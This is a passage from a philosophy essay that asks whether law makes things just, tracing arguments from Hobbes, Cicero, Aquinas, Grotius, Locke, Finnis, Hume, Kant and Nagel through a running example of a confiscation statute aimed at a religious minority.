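These scholars can all accept that a law can be bad by a standard the sovereign did not make. If equity is eternal, then the rule that a legislature should deal equally with the people it governs does not depend on any legislature, and most people who call the confiscation unjust are appealing to a very similar rule. So Hobbes accepts an independent standard, but he calls it equity rather than justice. He makes the constitutive claim about justice because he has tied that word to covenants. About equity he makes only the practical claim, that subjects should act on the sovereign's interpretation even when it is mistaken. Olsthoorn quotes him as saying that an interpretation "made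 by just authority, must not therefore always be true". On this view, a subject may think the statute iniquitous, and be right, but he should still obey it.

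## Natural law: a standard of justice that holds under every government

Natural law is the view that reason can discover principles of right conduct that hold under every government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) counts Hobbes as a full member of the tradition because he thought that God gives the laws of nature, that they bind everyone, and that anyone can know at least the basics. Cicero, Aquinas, Grotius and Locke, unlike Hobbes, thought that a ruler who breaks these principles can do his own subjects an injustice.

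### Cicero on voting for robbery

The Roman statesman Cicero gave a short and famous argument against the constitutive claim in *On the Laws (De Legibus)*, a dialogue he wrote in the last years of the Roman republic and David Fott translated in 2014. Cicero, who is also the main speaker, says it is most foolish to think that everything a people has approved in its laws is just. He asks whether the laws of the Thirty, the junta that ruled Athens in 404 BC, would have been just if the Athenians had been delighted with them. He thinks they would have been no more just than a Roman law from his own lifetime, which let the dictator kill any citizen he liked without a hearing. Then he makes the point general:

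1. If decrees make things just, then whatever a people, its leading men or its judges approve is just.
2. They could approve robbery, adultery or the forging of wills.
3. So if decrees make things just, people would have a right to rob, commit adultery and forge wills wherever a majority had voted for it.
4. But nobody would have such a right, whatever the majority had voted for.
5. So decrees do not make things just.

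The argument is valid, and the second step is hard to deny, so a defender of the constitutive claim has to reject the fourth. He can accept that robbery would be just after the vote, or he can say, with Hobbes, that what the majority had approved would no longer be robbery. Robbery means taking what belongs to someone else, and if law decides what belongs to whom, then a people that lets everyone take what they like has abolished ownership rather than made robbery just. Cicero's examples make this reply easier than it should be, because law does much to define property, marriage and wills. His law about the dictator is a better example. Hobbes could say that a killing the law allows isn't murder, but the belief that the dead man was wronged doesn't depend on the word "murder".

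Cicero supports the fourth step by comparing justice to health. If the votes of foolish people can change the nature of things, he asks, why don't they vote that ruinous things shall be wholesome? Later he compares a ruinous statute to an ignorant doctor's prescription, which is still poison even if the doctor calls it medicine. Hobbes agreed that a law can harm the people whatever the sovereign believes, but he defined injustice as breaking a covenant. So Cicero needs a reason to think that justice, like health, doesn't depend on what people agree to. He says that a tree or a horse is good because of its nature, not because of anyone's opinion, and that the same is true of human virtue, which is fully developed reason. This argument will persuade only people who already think that human nature sets a standard for conduct.

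The argument doesn't so much refute the constitutive claim as show that anyone who accepts it must deny that the dictator's victims were wronged. Most people are surer that the victims were wronged than they are of any premise in Hobbes's theory of rights, so it is reasonable for them to doubt the theory.

Cicero's other argument anticipates the Foole by some seventeen centuries. Suppose that justice is obedience to written law and that people should measure everything by their own advantage. If a man who fears only witnesses and judges meets a weak traveller carrying gold in a deserted place, his only reason to leave the gold alone is that someone might find out. Cicero concludes that if people set up justice for the sake of advantage, the same advantage will undermine it. This is a good argument against someone who accepts both suppositions, but it does not refute someone who thinks that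 law makes things just and who obeys the law out of respect for it.

Cicero also held that an act can be unjust before any written law forbids it. Rome had no written law against rape when Sextus Tarquinius, the king's son, raped Lucretia, but Cicero says that Tarquinius still broke an everlasting law.

The dialogue also gives reason for caution about how people use such a standard. Cicero's brother Quintus agrees that three Roman statutes, the Titian, the Appuleian and the Livian, were never really laws. Cicero approves, "especially" because the senate had repealed them in one line. But a senate can repeal good statutes just as quickly. All three were contested measures of reforming tribunes, so a reader may wonder whether they violated natural law or the senate merely opposed them.

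### What Aquinas leaves to lawmakers

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, worked out in much more detail how the standard relates to positive law. In the *Treatise on Law (QQ 90-94)*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he defines law as "an ordinance of reason for the common good" that whoever has care of the community makes and promulgates. The definition rules out a ruler's whims, rules that serve only his profit, the advice of private persons and secret rules. Roman jurists had written that whatever pleases the sovereign has the force of law. Aquinas accepts this only where the sovereign's will agrees with reason, and says that otherwise that will "would savor of lawlessness".

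For Aquinas, natural law starts from the precept that people should do good and avoid evil. This gives little guidance until the good is specified, which Aquinas does by looking at what people are naturally inclined to pursue. Like everything else that exists, they try to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and raise their young. And because they can reason, they want to know the truth and to live in society.

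Aquinas then explains how human laws come from the principles of natural law, in *Question 95. Human law* (from the *Summa*, published on the Catholic website New Advent). Lawmakers derive some laws as conclusions, as when "one must not kill" follows from "one should do harm to no man". They reach others by determination, which means settling a detail that natural law leaves open. Natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished, for example, but it does not fix the penalty. Aquinas compares this to a builder who has to build a house but must still choose its shape. Conclusions keep some of their force from natural law even after a legislature enacts them, while determinations have "no other force than that of human law".

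Traffic law shows how much this leaves to governments. Natural law forbids people to injure one another through carelessness, but that principle doesn't determine which side of the road a country should drive on. Sweden switched from the left to the right one morning in September 1967. Someone who drove on the left that afternoon endangered other people and wronged them, though he would have wronged nobody by doing so the day before. On questions that natural law leaves open, the constitutive claim is true, or nearly true, because lawmakers made one way of driving just and the other unjust, and could as easily have done the opposite.

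The ban on killing is different, because a man who killed his neighbour would still do him an injustice even if parliament had repealed the homicide statute and its penalty. But Aquinas's "conclusion" covers only the core of such a statute. The statute also contains many determinations, since reason alone does not settle whether a murderer should serve fifteen years or twenty, at what age a child becomes responsible, or whether the law should recognise degrees of murder.

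Determinations also have limits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Law Theories*, the legal philosopher John Finnis replaces Aquinas's example of a house with a maternity hospital. The architect could have designed almost every detail differently, but the commission for a maternity hospital rules out ceilings two feet high. Similarly, a government may set the speed limit outside a school a little higher or lower, but a limit of 200 kilometres an hour would not require drivers to take care.

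Aquinas says much the same about justice in New Advent's *Question 57. Right*. Some exchanges are just by their nature, as when a man gives something and gets back equal value. Others are just because the parties, or the whole community, have agreed to treat them as equal. Agreement can make something just only if it isn't contrary to natural justice, so no decree can make it lawful to steal.

Aquinas treats private property as largely a human arrangement. He says that nothing about a piece of land itself makes it belong to one man rather than another. People divide land among owners because owners cultivate it better and hold it more peacefully. Aquinas therefore agrees with Hobbes that nature does not determine who owns which field, but he denies that this allows lawmakers to do as they like with the fields.

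### When a law is unjust

New Advent's *Question 96. The power of human law* gives Aquinas's three tests for a just law: it must aim at the common good, lie within the lawmaker's authority, and distribute burdens in fair proportion. A law that fails any of these is unjust, and his examples are laws that burden subjects to satisfy the ruler's own greed or vanity, laws that exceed the power committed to him, and laws that impose burdens unequally.

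The statute confiscating the minority's houses and shops may pass the second test, since the legislature had the majority that the constitution requires. It might even pass the first, if the treasury spent the money on hospitals. But it fails the third, because it places the whole burden on people picked out by their religion. Aquinas says that unequal burdens make a law unjust even if the lawmaker has the common good in view. So the confiscation can be unjust even if who owned what was once indifferent, in Aristotle's sense. Aquinas can concede that the families had no natural title to their particular shops and still hold that the legislature wronged them by making them pay for everyone else.

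A subject's duty to obey then depends on the kind of injustice. Just laws bind in conscience, but laws that are unjust in the ways above are "acts of violence rather than laws" and do not, "except perhaps in order to avoid scandal or disturbance". A subject must never obey a law that requires idolatry or anything else contrary to divine law. Aquinas therefore accepts a limited form of the practical claim. A family may hide its silver without acting unjustly, though it should perhaps give the silver up if resistance would start a riot. The official who empties the shop has less justification for obeying, because he does the taking himself.

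Like Hobbes, Aquinas cites the verse about David's repentance, and he takes it to show that no man is competent to pass sentence on a king. But he infers only that nobody can force the king to obey the law. The king still ought to obey it, and Aquinas does not conclude, as Hobbes did, that Uriah suffered no injury.

He also held that subjects may depart from a good law only in a sudden emergency. If a besieged city has a law that the gates stay shut, and the enemy is chasing some of the city's defenders toward the walls, the guards should open the gates, because the law exists to protect the city. But if there is time to ask, the people in authority should decide.

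### Grotius and Locke: justice before government

Aquinas describes natural law as the share that rational creatures have in God's eternal plan for the universe. He defends God's command that Abraham kill Isaac on the ground that God may order anyone's death without injustice. But in *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he argues that what divine law commands is right by nature, and not only because the law commands it.

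The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius took this thought further. In *The Preliminary Discourse Concerning the Certainty of Right* (1625), he argues against Carneades, an ancient Greek sceptic. Carneades held that people make laws to serve their interests, which is why laws differ between countries and change over time. He considered natural right a fiction, since nature prompts every animal to seek its own advantage. He concluded that either there is no justice, or justice is extreme folly, because it makes people serve others at their own expense.

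Grotius replies that human beings also want to live peacefully with their own kind, and can understand general principles and act on them. To maintain society, they must leave other people's things alone, return what they have taken, keep their promises, repair the damage they cause through their own fault, and accept that wrongdoers deserve punishment. He then says that all this would hold even if there were no God or God took no care of human affairs, though nobody could grant this "without the greatest Wickedness". Mack, in an essay for the Online Library of Liberty, calls the passage bold but cautiously expressed. Grotius was not expressing doubt about God, since in the next paragraphs he credits God with putting these principles into human nature and treats God's will as a further source of law.

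Still, the passage made the standard available to people who disagreed about God, which mattered in 1625, when Protestant and Catholic rulers were fighting the Thirty Years War. Grotius was writing about the law of war and peace, which concerns rulers who have no common superior, the condition in which Hobbes would later say that nothing is unjust. Grotius complains of the saying that to a king or a sovereign city "nothing is unjust that is profitable". He answers that nobody calls a citizen a fool for keeping his country's laws to his own disadvantage, and that the same holds for a nation that keeps the laws common to all nations.

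He also traces civil law to a promise, much as Hobbes does. People who join a society promise, expressly or tacitly, to submit to what the majority or the sovereign decides. But the duty to keep promises comes from natural law, so Grotius calls nature the "Great Grandmother" of civil law. If that is right, people could already act justly or unjustly toward one another before they had any civil law. He treats property the same way in Chapter i. of *De Jure Belli et Pacis*. Human will introduced property, but once it exists, under natural law it is wrong to take what belongs to someone else against their will.

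According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hugo Grotius*, Grotius's early work derived the authority to govern, and even to punish, from the rights of natural persons. John Locke used that idea to argue for limits on government in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). If rulers hold only the powers people gave them, and people had no right to rob or enslave one another, then no ruler can have received such a right.

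Locke thought that people in the state of nature already have a duty not to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. He says two men who strike a bargain on a desert island are bound by it, because the duty to keep promises belongs to people as human beings, not as members of a society. People can also own things before there is a government. Each person owns his labour, so when he gathers apples from a wild tree, he mixes his labour with them and they become his. Locke argues that the gatherer doesn't need the consent of all mankind, because he would starve before he got it. But he must leave "enough, and as good" for others and must not let the fruit spoil. He thought people set up governments mainly to protect what they already have, and that the law of nature still binds legislators.

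On this view the families have a stronger complaint than they do on Aquinas's. The legislature took things that were theirs before it had any say over them, as well as sharing out a burden unfairly. But the stronger complaint is harder to support. It is unclear why mixing my labour with a thing makes the thing mine instead of wasting my labour. Few people could trace a town house back to someone who first cleared the ground, and Locke himself says that under governments the laws regulate property. He also counts a majority's consent to taxation as the consent of each owner, which gives a minority little protection. The families would do better to rely on his requirement that legislators keep one rule for rich and poor, for the favourite at court and the countryman at the plough. That requirement is close to Aquinas's test of fair proportion and does not depend on the argument that labour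 creates property.

Unlike Grotius, Locke did not move away from theology. He thought that people are God's workmanship and so may not destroy one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him among those who held that natural law is binding only because of a further command of God. Locke's use of natural law against governments, the most influential one, therefore rested on religious premises.

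### Finnis and the maxim that an unjust law is no law

Finnis gives the best-known modern version in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), where he begins with reasons for acting. Some things are worth having for their own sake, and a person who says he acted to stay alive or to find out the truth needs no further reason to make his action intelligible. Finnis lists seven of these basic goods: life, knowledge, aesthetic appreciation, play, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

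The goods alone don't distinguish right from wrong, because someone might rob a bank to pay for his studies. Finnis therefore adds requirements of practical reasonableness, which govern how people pursue the goods. *Validity and Obligation in Natural Law Theory* reports that there are nine, and that for Finnis they lead to morality. One forbids anyone to intend the destruction of an instance of a basic good, such as a person's life. Destroying it for no reason would treat it as worthless. Destroying it to bring about another instance would make sense only if the other were worth more, and Finnis holds that no instance of a basic good is worth more than, less than or the same as another. Many readers will object to that premise because they think saving five lives is better than saving one. Without it, this argument for an absolute ban fails, though there could be others.

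People who pursue these goods together need law because someone has to settle how they will do it. Finnis gives the example of traffic law. A country ought to regulate traffic to reduce collisions, and its legislature has chosen the right-hand side, so people ought to drive on the right. The legislature's choice is a social fact, and it gives people a new duty only in combination with the moral premise that traffic ought to be regulated, which the legislature did not create. The duty is presumptive, and a sufficiently serious injustice defeats it.

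This affects how Finnis reads the maxim that an unjust law is not a law. Aquinas took it from Augustine, who wrote that a law that is not just "seems to be no law at all". Read literally, it means that the confiscation statute has no legal validity, which is hard to believe given Austin's remark about the court that would hang him. Duke (2016), in *The Weak Natural Law Thesis*, notes that people often take the literal reading for a core commitment of natural law, but that Finnis and Mark Murphy, another contemporary natural lawyer, avoid it. They take the maxim to mean that an unjust law is defective as law, in the same way that people say a false friend is no friend or an argument full of fallacies is no argument.

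Aquinas's words fit this reading fairly well. He says that laws "may be unjust", which would be odd if he thought that no unjust law existed, and he calls such a law a perversion of law. Finnis says that whether an unjust law loses its validity depends on the context in which someone asks. A solicitor advising the families on what the courts will do should say that the statute is valid. If they ask whether they have any duty to hand over the keys, she can say that the statute lacks the authority that laws normally have.

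The weaker reading brings natural lawyers much closer to Hart than *Justice and Morality* suggested. They can agree with him that the confiscation statute is both law and unjust. Finnis calls positivist opposition to natural law pointless, because natural lawyers already accept that positive law depends on social facts. Disagreements remain about what judges should do with such a statute, and some natural lawyers go further than the weaker reading. Gustav Radbruch, a German jurist writing after the Second World War, argued that extreme injustice does deprive a statute of legal force. But the case against the constitutive claim does not need the strong reading, because if the statute is valid and unjust, then law does not fix what is just.

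### Slavery, interest and marriage

Natural lawyers have disagreed badly, though one might expect careful reasoners to agree if reason can discover principles that hold everywhere. Aristotle, for example, held that some people are slaves by nature. Roman jurists wrote that all human beings are born free by nature and that war introduced slavery. Aquinas thought that nothing in nature marks out one particular man as a slave instead of another, but accepted slavery as useful because some people benefit from being ruled by a wiser man. Locke denied that anyone could sell himself into slavery, but allowed victors in a just war to enslave their captives.

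Aquinas condemned charging interest on a loan as selling something that does not exist, while later theologians let a lender charge for the profit he had given up by lending. Theorists still disagree about marriage. Grotius thought monogamy better but would not say that polygamy was strictly contrary to natural law. Finnis's 1980 list of basic goods had no separate entry for marriage. By 1996 he had added what he calls "the marital good", and the political theorist Stephen Macedo had argued against including it.

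Natural lawyers' general reply goes back to Cicero. He says that people agree about what they see and hear because nobody sets out to corrupt their senses, whereas parents, nurses, teachers, poets, the stage and pleasure all corrupt their minds. Aquinas says more precisely that the most general principles are the same for everyone and known to everyone, but that passion, bad habits or corrupt customs can hide the detailed conclusions. His example, taken from Julius Caesar, is the ancient Germans, who he says did not think theft wrong. The Underground Thomist, a website about Aquinas, disputes the usual reading of this remark, that the Germans simply did not know theft was wrong, because it would make Aquinas contradict himself. Caesar wrote only that the Germans saw no disgrace in raids outside their own tribe's borders, so they may still have condemned theft at home.

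The main weakness of the reply about corruption is that both sides of a dispute can use it. A slave-owner could say that sentimental poets had corrupted the abolitionists' judgement. Disagreements sometimes have better explanations. Someone might say that theologians kept the principle of equal value for equal value but revised their conclusion about interest when merchants could show that a loan had cost them a profitable investment. Slavery is harder to explain this way, because Aquinas knew what slavery was and had read the jurists who said that people are born free.

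These disagreements are good evidence that reason is less reliable about justice than Cicero supposed, but they give little support to the constitutive claim that law fixes what is just. Anyone who says that Aquinas was wrong about slavery is judging his view by a standard other than thirteenth-century law. If law fixed what was just, countries that abolished slavery would have changed what was just without correcting any mistake, and few people who raise this objection believe that.

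### From human nature to duty

Grotius points out that small children show compassion before anyone teaches them to. A critic can accept this but doubt that it shows how people should act, since children also hit one another without being taught. Whenever natural lawyers argue from what people are like to what they must do, they seem to break the rule, usually attributed to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

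One reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that to satisfy the rule, the argument needs only another premise, a "bridge" between human nature and human good. One such premise is that what completes a thing's nature is good for it. Adding it makes the argument valid but moves the dispute to the new premise, which Hobbes would reject.

Finnis denies that he makes the inference. He says that what is good for people depends on their nature, but that they learn what is good by asking what is worth pursuing, not by first studying human nature. They learn about their nature partly from the answers. A child who enjoys finding things out can grasp that knowledge is worth having without any theory of the species. Finnis also thinks that a sceptic who denies that there are any good reasons for acting refutes himself. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that knowledge is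 good, but it helps less with deciding which goods belong on the list. People pursue power and prestige at least as persistently as they pursue beauty, yet natural lawyers leave power and prestige off their lists. They can say that people want power as a means to other things, or that some inclinations are corrupt, but then they are using a standard that does not come from the inclinations themselves.

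Justice raises a further problem because it concerns what people owe to others. I have a reason to look after my own life because it is good, but the good of your life gives me a reason to respect it only if I should count your good as well as mine. Finnis argues that I should, using principles such as the Golden Rule, which he thinks reason requires of anyone who considers all the goods together and not only in his own life. Hobbes's laws of nature include a version of the same rule, but he recommends it because it keeps people alive. Every theory of justice, including Hobbes's, has difficulty showing that the rule binds someone who could safely ignore it.

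### Whether the principles can decide cases

A critic might accept these principles but object that they settle very little, since "do good and avoid evil" is too general to decide a lawsuit. Aquinas admits that principles become less reliable as they become more specific. For instance, people should return what others have left in their keeping, but not if the owner wants his weapons back to fight against their country. He says that each added condition creates new ways for the rule to fail.

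Natural lawyers disagree about how to get from goods to rules. Germain Grisez, an American philosopher who worked with Finnis, relied on one master principle, that people should choose only what is compatible with "integral human fulfillment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he assumes a good deal about morality to defend this principle. Others test each proposed rule by asking whether what it forbids involves a mistake about the goods. Still others rely on the judgement of a wise person, but this doesn't help people who disagree about who is wise.

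Part of the reply is that the theory is not meant to settle every detail. If natural law did that, nobody would need legislatures. Aquinas thought it did not, so he left the determination of details to lawmakers. Finnis even denies that every hard case has one right answer in law, since two or three answers may each be correct while many others are wrong.

Aquinas's test of fair proportion works best in extreme cases. By that test, a statute that takes everything from a religious minority and nothing from anyone else is unjust, and no plausible account of the common good could justify it. Suppose the legislature instead taxes land at twice the rate of trade, and most farmers belong to the minority. The legislature might say that land is easier to assess, or that merchants already pay customs duties, and the farmers might say that both reasons are pretexts. The test still identifies what to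 argue about, but people who accept it could study the accounts carefully and still disagree about whether the tax is unjust.

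## Justice made by convention or completed by the state

Hobbes thought people own nothing until a government protects their possessions, and Locke thought they own what they have worked on even without a government. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, agreed with Hobbes that property is a human invention and with Locke that it is older than government. Immanuel Kant and the contemporary American philosopher Thomas Nagel also accept part of each view, though they disagree about which part of justice needs a state.

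### Hume: rules older than government

Hume's chapter *Of the origin of justice and property*, published in 1740, asks why people have rules about possessions. Nobody can take another person's peace of mind, and someone who injures my body gains no use of it. A thief can, however, carry off my grain and eat it, and there is never enough grain for everyone. People also care most about themselves, then about family and friends, and only weakly about strangers. Hume did not think this made them mainly selfish, since most heads of families spend more on their wives and children than on their own pleasures. But a father who will do anything for his children threatens his neighbour's grain as much as a selfish man does.

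If either the scarcity or the partiality disappeared, the rules would have no purpose. Nobody claims the air, and close friends don't keep accounts. Hume noticed that poets who imagined a golden age, with rivers of wine and milk, also left out the distinction between mine and thine. He therefore called justice an artificial virtue, meaning that people had invented it to deal with these two problems, but he did not think this made it arbitrary.

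Hume thought people developed the conventions of justice without a legislature or promises. His example is two men rowing a boat. Each pulls his oar because the other does, though they have promised each other nothing. In the same way, I leave your grain alone as long as you leave mine alone. The practice spreads slowly, as people find out what happens when someone breaks it. Hume thought languages and money had developed like this too. Hobbes had derived justice from covenants, but Hume thought promising was itself one of the conventions that a theory of justice has to explain.

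The benefit of justice comes from the whole practice and often not from the single act. A man who returns a fortune to a miser acts justly, though the public would be better off if he kept it. People first follow the rules out of self-interest, and later come to disapprove of breaches that don't affect them, because they sympathise with whoever suffers. Hume allows that politicians and parents encourage this feeling, but he denies that politicians could have created it, because words like "honourable" would mean nothing to people with no feelings of approval to begin with.

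Later chapters of *A Treatise of Human Nature* set out three rules. Possession must be stable, owners may transfer things by consent, and people must keep their promises. Under the first rule alone, a man with two ploughs and no ox could not trade a plough for an ox, so people need the second. The second covers only goods that are ready to hand over, so they need the third if one farmer is to help with another's harvest today in return for help tomorrow. Hume says all three rules come before government, and that a small, poor society can live by them without one, as he believed some American tribes did. Larger and richer societies need magistrates because people give in to small, immediate gains and forget how much they depend on general order.

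For Hume, law supplies enforcement and a good deal of detail, but justice exists without it. Like Hobbes, he writes that there was neither justice nor injustice in the state of nature, but he explains that he means there was no property to violate, not that anyone was allowed to violate it. He also thinks the state of nature is a philosopher's fiction, because any parent with more than one child has to establish rules about possessions, so Hobbes's thesis is true of a condition in which nobody has ever lived.

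Hume's standard corrects both sides because it depends on people but not on lawmakers. A critic of natural law may show that people made the rules of property, but it does not follow that a sovereign made them.

It is less clear how well the standard protects anyone. The statute that confiscated the minority's houses and shops breaks the rule of stable possession, which is older than any legislature. But in *Of Justice* (1751), Hume allows civil laws to "extend, restrain, modify, and alter the rules of natural justice" for the convenience of the community. He could still object to the confiscation, because a law that lets a majority take whatever it wants makes everyone's possessions insecure. More worryingly, in the same work he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He says that humanity would require us to treat them gently,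 but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. He remarks that Europeans had been tempted to think they stood in this relation to the Indians.

If justice begins because each side gains by restraint, the strong have no reason to include people who can't hurt them. Hume can reply that sympathy later extends the rules to everyone, and often it does. But he also says that sympathy is weakest toward strangers, and the majority may regard the minority as strangers. His account is also little help in judging whether a division of property is fair. He argues that everyone gains from stable possession compared with a life of universal violence, but by that measure a landless labourer could gain even if one family owned the whole country.

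### Kant: rights that need a public judge

Kant argued in *The Science of Right* (1797) that the standard of justice comes from reason alone, not from anyone's advantage. Under this standard, each person's freedom must be compatible with everyone else's under a universal law. It follows that everyone has an innate right not to be subject to another person's choice. Tying someone up therefore wrongs them even where there is no government.

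Things outside my body are harder. Suppose I fence a field and go away for a week. If the field is mine, you wrong me by grazing your sheep on it, even though you don't touch me. Yesterday you had no duty to keep off this field, and today you have one because of something I did. Kant's argument in §8 can be set out in five steps:

1. When I declare that the field is mine, I claim that everyone else has a duty to keep off it.
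2. One person's will cannot impose such a duty on everyone else, because that would make their freedom depend on his choice.
3. So only a will that includes everyone's can impose it.
4. There is such a will, with the power to give everyone security, only where people live under public law.
5. So external things can be fully mine only where there is public law.

Kant also says that I need not respect your field without some assurance that you will respect mine. Hobbes had said much the same about covenants. But the second step does not rest on fear. In §44, Kant says that the problem would remain however good and law-abiding people were, since each would still do what seemed right to him. Two honest neighbours may disagree about where a boundary runs, and neither has authority to impose his answer on the other.

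Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, calls this the problem of unilateral choice and takes it to cover all political authority, because some person or group has to make, apply and enforce every positive law. He also reads it as a direct argument against Locke. Kant could agree that Locke's apple-gatherer may eat the apples without anyone's consent, and still ask how filling a basket gave everyone else a new duty. Wolff (2011) puts Kant's conclusion more strongly, saying that the possibility of property entails a social contract.

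Kant says in §9 that people can have provisional rights to things before there is a state, so the field is not free for anyone to take. A provisional right carries a presumption that public law will later confirm it. Meanwhile the holder may keep out anyone who wants the field but refuses to join him under a common law. His right becomes conclusive when a public authority recognises, defines and protects it. Kant needs provisional rights because, as he points out in §44, if people had no rights to things even provisionally, they would have no duties about them either, and so no duty to leave the state of nature. He thinks they do have that duty if they can't avoid living side by side, and that they may force one another to fulfil it.

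Kant can describe the state of nature as devoid of justice and still disagree with Hobbes, because he means that no judge is competent to give a binding decision when people dispute their rights. Two football teams that play without a referee can still commit fouls, but neither captain can award his own team a penalty. On Hobbes's view, the players would have no rules to break until the referee arrived, except for any agreements they had already made with each other. Kant comes closest to Hobbes in §42, where he says that people who feud while intending to stay in a lawless condition do one another no wrong, but he adds that they do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to stay in it.

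Scholars disagree about how much a provisional right amounts to. *Property and the Will* compares Kant with Gottfried Achenwall, the natural lawyer whose textbook Kant used in his lectures. Achenwall thought a private act of will could create ownership. The article concludes that for Kant only the general will can, so ownership is possible only in a rightful state. Others read Kant as much closer to Locke. Kant's wording supports both readings, because he calls such possession "merely" provisional in some places and real in others. But he lets the holder use force to keep people out, which would be strange if the holder had no right at all. An intermediate reading, on which the right is real but incomplete, seems to fit the text best.

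There is an obvious objection to the argument from unilateral will. Legislators are particular people too, and a majority that votes to take the shops looks very much like one group imposing its choice on another. Kant's answer is that a legislature has authority only because it acts for everyone. In an essay of 1793, he wrote that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, and gave the example of a law making one class hereditary rulers. The confiscation fails this test, because the minority could not agree to terms on which everyone's holdings were secure except its own. Kant can therefore say what Hobbes could not, that the legislature did the families an injustice. (He also denied that subjects may rebel against such a legislature, but that concerns obedience, not justice.)

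### Nagel: equality among fellow citizens

In *The Problem of Global Justice*, Nagel (2005) finds it hard to deny Hobbes's claim that justice depends on sovereignty, but he doesn't think the connection has to rest on self-interest. People who sincerely want to live on fair terms still can't produce a fair labour market or a fair tax system just by behaving well individually. They need common rules and some assurance that others will follow them, and in a large population only a central authority can provide these.

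So far this is a practical point, which a believer in universal justice could accept. Nagel calls such people cosmopolitans. They think we owe fairness to everyone in principle, and that separate states are an obstacle to providing it. He contrasts this view with what he calls the political conception, and finds an example of it in Rawls. On this conception, people have claims to equality against one another because they share a state, so inequality between people who do not share one is not unjust.

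Nagel does not extend this to all of morality. He thinks that everyone has rights against violence and slavery and to freedom of speech and worship, and that people keep these rights when they join a state. He also thinks we owe help to people in desperate need wherever they live. He cites figures, already some years old when he wrote, showing that about a fifth of the world's population lived on less than a dollar a day, while average income in the rich economies was 75 dollars a day. He calls this a humanitarian disaster to which rich countries must respond. But in his view, if the poorest countries reached a decent minimum, their citizens would have no further claim on rich countries. He thinks only fellow citizens owe one another democracy, non-discrimination, equal opportunity and a fair distribution of wealth.

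Nagel thinks the state makes this difference because it imposes its rules on its members by force while also claiming to act in their name and expecting them to accept its decisions. Citizens are therefore both subject to the system and jointly responsible for it. If it makes a child's prospects depend on the parents' wealth, each citizen can ask why he should support it. A foreigner turned away at the border may suffer far more. But the state doesn't claim to act for him or expect him to uphold its immigration law, so in Nagel's view it need only respect his basic rights.

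This differs from the claim that coercion alone creates duties of justice, which is closer to the philosopher Michael Blake's view. It also differs from an account Freeman describes, in which citizens owe one another equality because they provide each other with the basic conditions of social life.

Nagel can condemn the confiscation on two grounds. It punishes people for their religion, which would be wrong anywhere, and it denies them equal treatment by their own state. Suppose the same legislature instead subsidised its wheat farmers and thereby ruined farmers abroad. Nagel calls such subsidies indecent when they shut out poor countries, but on grounds of humanity rather than justice. He admits that the political conception is convenient for people in rich countries but rightly says this doesn't make it false. He finds the choice between the two conceptions difficult and thinks the political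 one is only probably correct.

Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, separates three things people might mean when they say that justice requires shared institutions. The institutions may be an existence condition, without which demands of justice don't arise; a constitutive condition, which is part of what justice demands; or an instrumental condition, which is a means of achieving justice. The distinction matters most when the institutions are missing. Two people have spousal duties to each other only if they are married, and nobody has to marry in order to acquire those duties. But if sick people need a hospital and there isn't one, that is a reason to build it.

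Nagel's argument about assurance shows only that a state is an instrumental condition of justice. By itself, it would support building global institutions, so his thesis depends on his other argument, about joint responsibility. Abizadeh's terms also distinguish the other philosophers. For Hobbes, apart from the awkward cases of the cow and the ransom, a sovereign is an existence condition. For Locke, government is a means of protecting rights people already have. For Kant, public authority is closest to a constitutive condition because rights to things are incomplete without it, which is why he thinks people have a duty to create one.

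Abizadeh's main objection is that Nagel's principle is perverse. If a state owes equality only to those in whose name it claims to act, "a tyrant can exempt himself from the demands of justice" by not claiming to act in his subjects' name. Nagel had considered colonial governments and replied that they do owe their subjects justice, because these governments expect their subjects to uphold the law and claim to serve their interests. Abizadeh answers that some rulers will fall outside the category however widely it is drawn. A. J. Julius makes a similar criticism in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006). He suggests that people need to justify themselves to others whenever they try to get those others to act in ways that serve their own ends, as traders and governments do across borders all the time.

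Nagel can reply, in part, that a tyrant who enslaves people can still be criticized for violating their most basic rights. But suppose a conqueror feeds his subjects, lets them speak and worship as they like, keeps nearly everything they produce above subsistence, and tells them he rules for his own benefit. On Nagel's principle, they have no claim to a fairer share, but would acquire one if he started pretending to rule for their good. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that claiming to act in people's name is at most one of several things that can create duties of equality.

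Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No Justice Outside the State?"), object to the gap that Nagel leaves between humanitarian aid and full equality. They distinguish weak statism, the view that only fellow citizens owe one another equality, from strong statism, the view that people who don't share a state owe one another only the humanitarian minimum. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. Cohen and Sabel use the International Labour Organization and the World Trade Organization as examples. A country can't realistically leave the world trading system, and the rules of trade affect what its workers earn. The people who make those rules should therefore give some weight to the workers' interests and answer for their decisions, even if they don't have to make everyone equal. Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, also keeps Nagel's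 political approach while rejecting strong statism.

Nagel had anticipated a sliding scale of this sort and thought it less plausible than either of the simpler views. He thought bodies like the WTO only carry out bargains between governments, which answer to their own citizens. *Justice, authority, and the world order* accepts for the sake of argument that justice arises only where there is political authority, and replies that the WTO already has enough of it. But Cohen and Sabel's reply does not depend on how much authority the WTO has, because people in many relationships owe each other more than rescue and less than equality. An employer, for example, owes her staff a hearing before she closes a factory, even if the factory is abroad.

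The Mises Review's *Indifference to the World* (2005) criticizes Nagel from the opposite, libertarian side. It says that he has unintentionally exposed an unfounded premise in Rawls, who held that people don't deserve to gain more than others from superior talents. One could develop the criticism by asking why it should be unjust that some people are born without a talent for golf if it isn't unjust that some are born in poor countries. Nagel would answer that fellow citizens jointly uphold the rules that make golf talent so valuable. The libertarian would reply that the golfer's winnings are his own no matter who upholds the rules.

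### Whether taxes take what people already own

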